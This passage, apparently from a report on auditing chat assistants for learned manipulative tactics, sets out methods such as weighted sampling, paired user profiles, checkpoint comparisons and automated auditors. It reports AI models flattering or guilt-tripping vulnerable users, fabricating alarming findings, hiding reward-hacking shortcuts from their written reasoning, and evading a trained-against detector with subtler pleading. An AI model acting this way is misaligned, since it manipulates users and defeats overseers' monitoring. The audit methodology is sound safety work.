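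Having people check the flags takes much less work. If they read a random 1,000 of the 11,580 flagged conversations, they should find about 138 true cases, which gives an estimate of 1,600 true cases among all the flags, plus or minus about 250. This estimate doesn't require knowing the false-positive rate. They would then read some unflagged conversations to look for cases the judge missed. This is harder, because even if they found none in 3,000 unflagged conversations, up to about 1,000 missed cases could remain.

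### Choosing conversations to read

Reading conversations at random works poorly for finding a tactic this rare. The chance that n random conversations include at least one case is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, so an auditor would need to read about 1,500 for a 95% chance of seeing one. To estimate the rate to within 0.05 percentage points, the auditor would need about 31,000.

The system at Pinterest gets more information from each label by sampling more heavily from posts that many people saw or that another model scored as risky. It then weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection, which removes the bias from this uneven sampling. Pinterest has run the system daily for more than a year, and using a language model to label posts cut costs more than tenfold. The system's estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is another reason not to rely on complaints.

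An auditor using this approach on chat logs could read one in ten of the conversations that contain a goodbye and one in 1,000 of the rest. To estimate the total, the auditor would count each case found among the goodbyes as ten and each case found elsewhere as 1,000. Every conversation needs some chance of being selected, or the audit will miss tactics that occur in unexpected places. But a single case that counts as 1,000 can distort the estimate, so the auditor should check how much the result depends on a few such cases.

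To detect targeting, the auditor should sample users and read each one's whole history. Suppose the million conversations come from 100,000 users, and all 2,000 cases involve just 50 people, each with 100 conversations. Sampling one conversation per user would yield about 20 cases, or 0.02%, which is a tenth of the rate across all conversations. It would also hide that the tactic appears in 40% of those 50 people's conversations.

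The conversations that people label to check the judge should come from the same random sampling. Yue and colleagues instead chose scenarios for human annotation partly by how many manipulation strategies their judge had found. This gives annotators plenty to label, but auditors can't use such a sample to estimate how often the judge would raise a false alarm in ordinary conversation.

### Users who differ in one trait

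An auditor can test for targeting by sending the model the same message with two user profiles that differ in one trait. For example, the message might ask whether the user should quit her job to sell candles. One profile could say that she trusts the assistant more than she trusts her friends, and the other that she seldom discusses personal matters with it.

Suppose the auditor runs 200 such pairs with different messages. In 30 pairs, the model leaves out the financial risks only for the trusting user, and in 10 it leaves them out only for the other user. It treats both users alike in the remaining 160. If the trait made no difference, the 40 unequal pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

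The auditor should compare what the replies tell the user, such as whether they mention the risks, as well as how warm they are. A difference in tone alone would not be suspicious, because a considerate person also speaks more gently to someone who is struggling.

Williams and colleagues' comparison of matched users shows that this test can expose targeting in a model trained on simulated feedback. Their model could also target users by their favourite colour, so the auditor should include traits with no obvious connection to vulnerability. But testing 100 traits at the usual 5% significance level would produce about five false alarms even if the model treated everyone alike, so any trait that stands out needs a second test on new messages.

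Logs can help an auditor decide which traits to test. The auditor could fit a statistical model that predicts flags from users' traits, then edit the strongest predictors one at a time. The logs can't replace the edited pairs, because real users who differ in one recorded trait also differ in many that nobody recorded. For example, lonely users may talk to an assistant late at night about painful subjects, and the loneliness, the hour or the subject could explain why it flatters them more.

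### Lining up conversations by an event

A timed tactic may barely affect the average rate over a conversation. To find one, the auditor lines up conversations at a particular event, such as a complaint, and calculates how often the tactic appears in each reply before and after it. Suppose praise occurs in 10% of replies before a complaint, 31% of first replies after it and 14% of second replies. The average over a 20-turn conversation would be only about 11%.

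Some of the jump could still be deserved praise rather than timed flattery, because users who complain may have been patient or found an error themselves. To check, the auditor can replay the conversations with the complaint reworded as a neutral report of the same error, such as "The total in row 9 is still wrong." If praise then falls from 31% to 12%, the user's annoyance accounts for most of the jump.

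De Freitas and colleagues' study lined up replies by goodbyes, so the method has the most support for that event. However, the goodbyes in the study were scripted. In real logs, a user might say "I should go to bed" and keep talking for an hour, so the auditor would have to decide beforehand which messages count as goodbyes.

Rating requests are harder to study because a model can't adjust its behavior ahead of a request it can't predict. It could only learn cues that tend to precede one, such as a user's thanks or the end of a task, so the auditor should also line up conversations by those cues. But people are also most likely to deserve praise when they finish something, so praise at that point may be warranted. Comparing two checkpoints' responses at the same moments would help, since the users' work is identical and only the model has changed.

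### The same prompts before and after feedback training

These checks don't show where a tactic came from, and a pattern that looks like learned targeting can arise without being rewarded, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models. To trace a tactic to feedback, the auditor gives the same prompts to checkpoints from before and after the feedback training. If the earlier model pleads in 20 of 5,000 replies to goodbyes and the later one in 60, and they differ only in that training, the feedback probably caused the increase. Repeating the training from a different random starting point would show whether the result is a fluke of one run.

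In a related test, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had learned only from general text and example replies, without the later stages of training. Part of the test used 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio. The two versions behaved very similarly across the tests, which suggests that the later stages had little effect on the behaviours the team measured. These included cheating on programming tasks and refusing harmless requests, but the team's post doesn't mention timed flattery or guilt. The team also warns that many of the judge models' detections on user prompts were probably false positives, and such noise could easily hide a small increase in a rare tactic.

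A judge's error rates can also change with the model it judges. Suppose 2% of replies guilt-trip the user both before and after training, but the later model writes more warmly, which raises the judge's false-positive rate from 1% to 2%. If the judge's sensitivity stays at 80%, the share of replies it flags rises from about 2.6% to 3.6%. An auditor who corrects both flag rates using the old error rates will wrongly conclude that guilt-tripping rose from 2% to 3.2%.

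In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that a judge's error rates differed between two models that answered biology questions. Fiedler scores a judge by adding the share of positives it labels correctly to the share of negatives it labels correctly and subtracting one, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. One judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's. Applying the same error rates to both models could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. An auditor should therefore have people label a separate sample from each checkpoint, without telling them which checkpoint wrote which reply.

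An auditor who takes prompts from logs can fairly compare two checkpoints only on the next reply. The user's later messages in the log respond to the model that was in use at the time, and the user might have reacted differently to what either checkpoint wrote. Comparing whole conversations requires new users, simulated or real.

### What earns approval when the answer is equally good

An auditor can also examine whether users' ratings would reward a tactic. The auditor has to measure each reply's success separately from the ratings, for example by running the corrected code, and then compare ratings among equally successful replies. Otherwise, a warm apology may appear to raise ratings when users are actually rating the better correction that came with it.

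In this hypothetical example, each cell shows the share of 500 conversations that received a thumbs-up after the assistant made a mistake and apologised.

| | Warm apology | Brief apology |
|---|---|---|
| Next attempt works | 70% | 68% |
| Next attempt fails | 30% | 12% |

A warm apology raises approval by 18 points when the assistant doesn't fix the problem, but makes little difference when it does. Training on these ratings would therefore reward warm apologies most when they replace a correction.

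The auditor should also calculate how often a correction follows an apology. If the next attempt works 55% of the time after a warm apology and 56% after a brief one, warmth doesn't help users predict whether the assistant will fix the problem. It also helps to separate cases where the assistant was at fault from cases where it wasn't, much as Zhang and colleagues did with people's conduct. If the assistant apologises to 8% of calm users and 45% of angry ones when its answer was right, it is responding to anger rather than error.

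The main weakness of this test is that people choose whether to rate. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a failed answer may be generous by nature, and the assistant may apologise more warmly to generous people because they write more warmly themselves. Comparing ratings by the same user controls for stable differences between people, but not for changes in mood. A more reliable method is to show people two replies with the same correction but different apologies, as Ashktorab and colleagues did.

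An auditor with access to the reward model can run an easier test that involves no users. The auditor adds a guilt-inducing sentence to thousands of existing replies and checks whether their scores rise. Adding a harmless sentence of the same length to other copies of the same replies would show whether extra length alone raises the scores.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. Such a framework might let an auditor predict from the ratings how much more common a tactic should become, then compare checkpoints to check the prediction.

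### Automated probing with simulated users

Logs contain only the situations that users happened to create, so an auditor may find too few examples of a suspicious one. The auditor can then have a language model play the user and repeat the situation hundreds of times, varying the user's anger, attachment or willingness to leave. Simulated users tend to disclose more than people do, so it is better to start each simulation from a real opening message where privacy rules allow this.

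Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models through conversation. They had planted hidden behaviours in those models using secret instructions. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings when it was rewarded for how concerning its findings looked, and to state conclusions it hadn't established when it was rewarded for identifying the hidden behaviour correctly.

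The reward worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and chose the stronger one. Half of the training used models with no hidden behaviour. This setup kept false alarms very rare, and the small auditor scored 72.7 for investigation quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the models that an auditor of chat tactics tests should likewise be known not to use the tactic, so that the auditor can't succeed by always reporting one.

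These results may overstate how well automated auditors would find learned tactics, because the planted behaviours follow from explicit instructions. A learned tactic may be only a slight change in when the model apologises. Wen and colleagues' probe failed to detect learned flaws, although an earlier version had detected planted ones. Rosu and Wang also note that automated auditors often conduct unrealistic investigations. A model that detects it isn't talking to a real user may behave better than usual.

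### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they reply, and an auditor can sometimes find a comment there about a user's loneliness or a decision not to mention an error. A judge that reads both the reasoning and the reply should label them separately, because a model may reject flattery in its reasoning, or flatter the user without mentioning it there.

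A model's written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to its behavior if training penalizes what the reasoning contains. Google observed this in a small training run, not part of any production model, after accidentally applying to the model's written reasoning a penalty for reward hacking through shortcuts. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, but features of the model's solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

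In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The same thing could happen with flattery, although the shortcuts in that run were not manipulative tactics. If a developer penalised a model for writing "praise her so she rates this highly", the model might stop writing the sentence but keep praising her. An auditor who searched the reasoning for such plans would then find fewer of them while the flattery continued. Even without such a penalty, a lack of incriminating reasoning is weak evidence that a model is not manipulating users, as Williams and colleagues'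 scratchpad analysis showed.

### The danger of training against the detector

The same problem can affect the replies. Suppose an assistant pleads with users in 100 of 10,000 replies to goodbyes, and a judge flags 80 of them. The developer then penalises every flagged reply in training. Afterwards, the assistant pleads in 60 of 10,000 replies, using subtler language, and the judge flags six. Flags have fallen by more than 90%, but pleading has fallen by only 40%. Because the judge's sensitivity has dropped from 80% to 10%, correcting for the old error rate would make the remaining pleading look about an eighth as common as it is.

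Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that when breaking a rule still increases reward after an imperfect monitor's penalties, training can favour violations that the monitor misses. Filtering has a similar weakness. Williams and colleagues found that, with filtering, their booking assistant stopped lying and began talking users out of booking.

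A developer can reduce this danger by keeping some judges, prompts and human labels out of training and using them only to measure the result. Choosing between models by their audit scores also favors models whose tactics the detector misses, though much less than training on every flag does, so the developer should replace these tests periodically. Changing the reward that reinforced the tactic is safer still. For example, if warm apologies earn approval only when the next attempt fails, the developer could wait until the user has tested the correction before counting the rating.

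### Auditing without exposing users

The tests for targeting and timing require long histories, personal traits and conversations from people's worst moments, all of which privacy rules protect. Removing names isn't always enough, because someone's account of a divorce or an illness may still identify them. Summaries of conversation clusters, like those Clio produces, protect users better but can miss the tactics the audit is meant to find.

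Contro and colleagues suggest small detectors that could run on a user's own device, so that the conversation wouldn't have to be sent to a remote model. Their small model did about as well as Gemini overall and slightly better on guilt-tripping, where it found 70% of cases and 65% of its flags were correct. With such detectors, a company could collect only counts, such as how many replies to goodbyes contained guilt-tripping. But it would need another way to check the flags, perhaps by asking a small group of users for permission to read their flagged conversations.

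Much of the audit doesn't need real users' data after the first search. Once an auditor suspects from the logs that a model flatters people who mention living alone, they can write new profiles and messages with that trait and run the paired tests on those. Independent researchers could repeat the tests on both checkpoints without seeing anyone's conversations.
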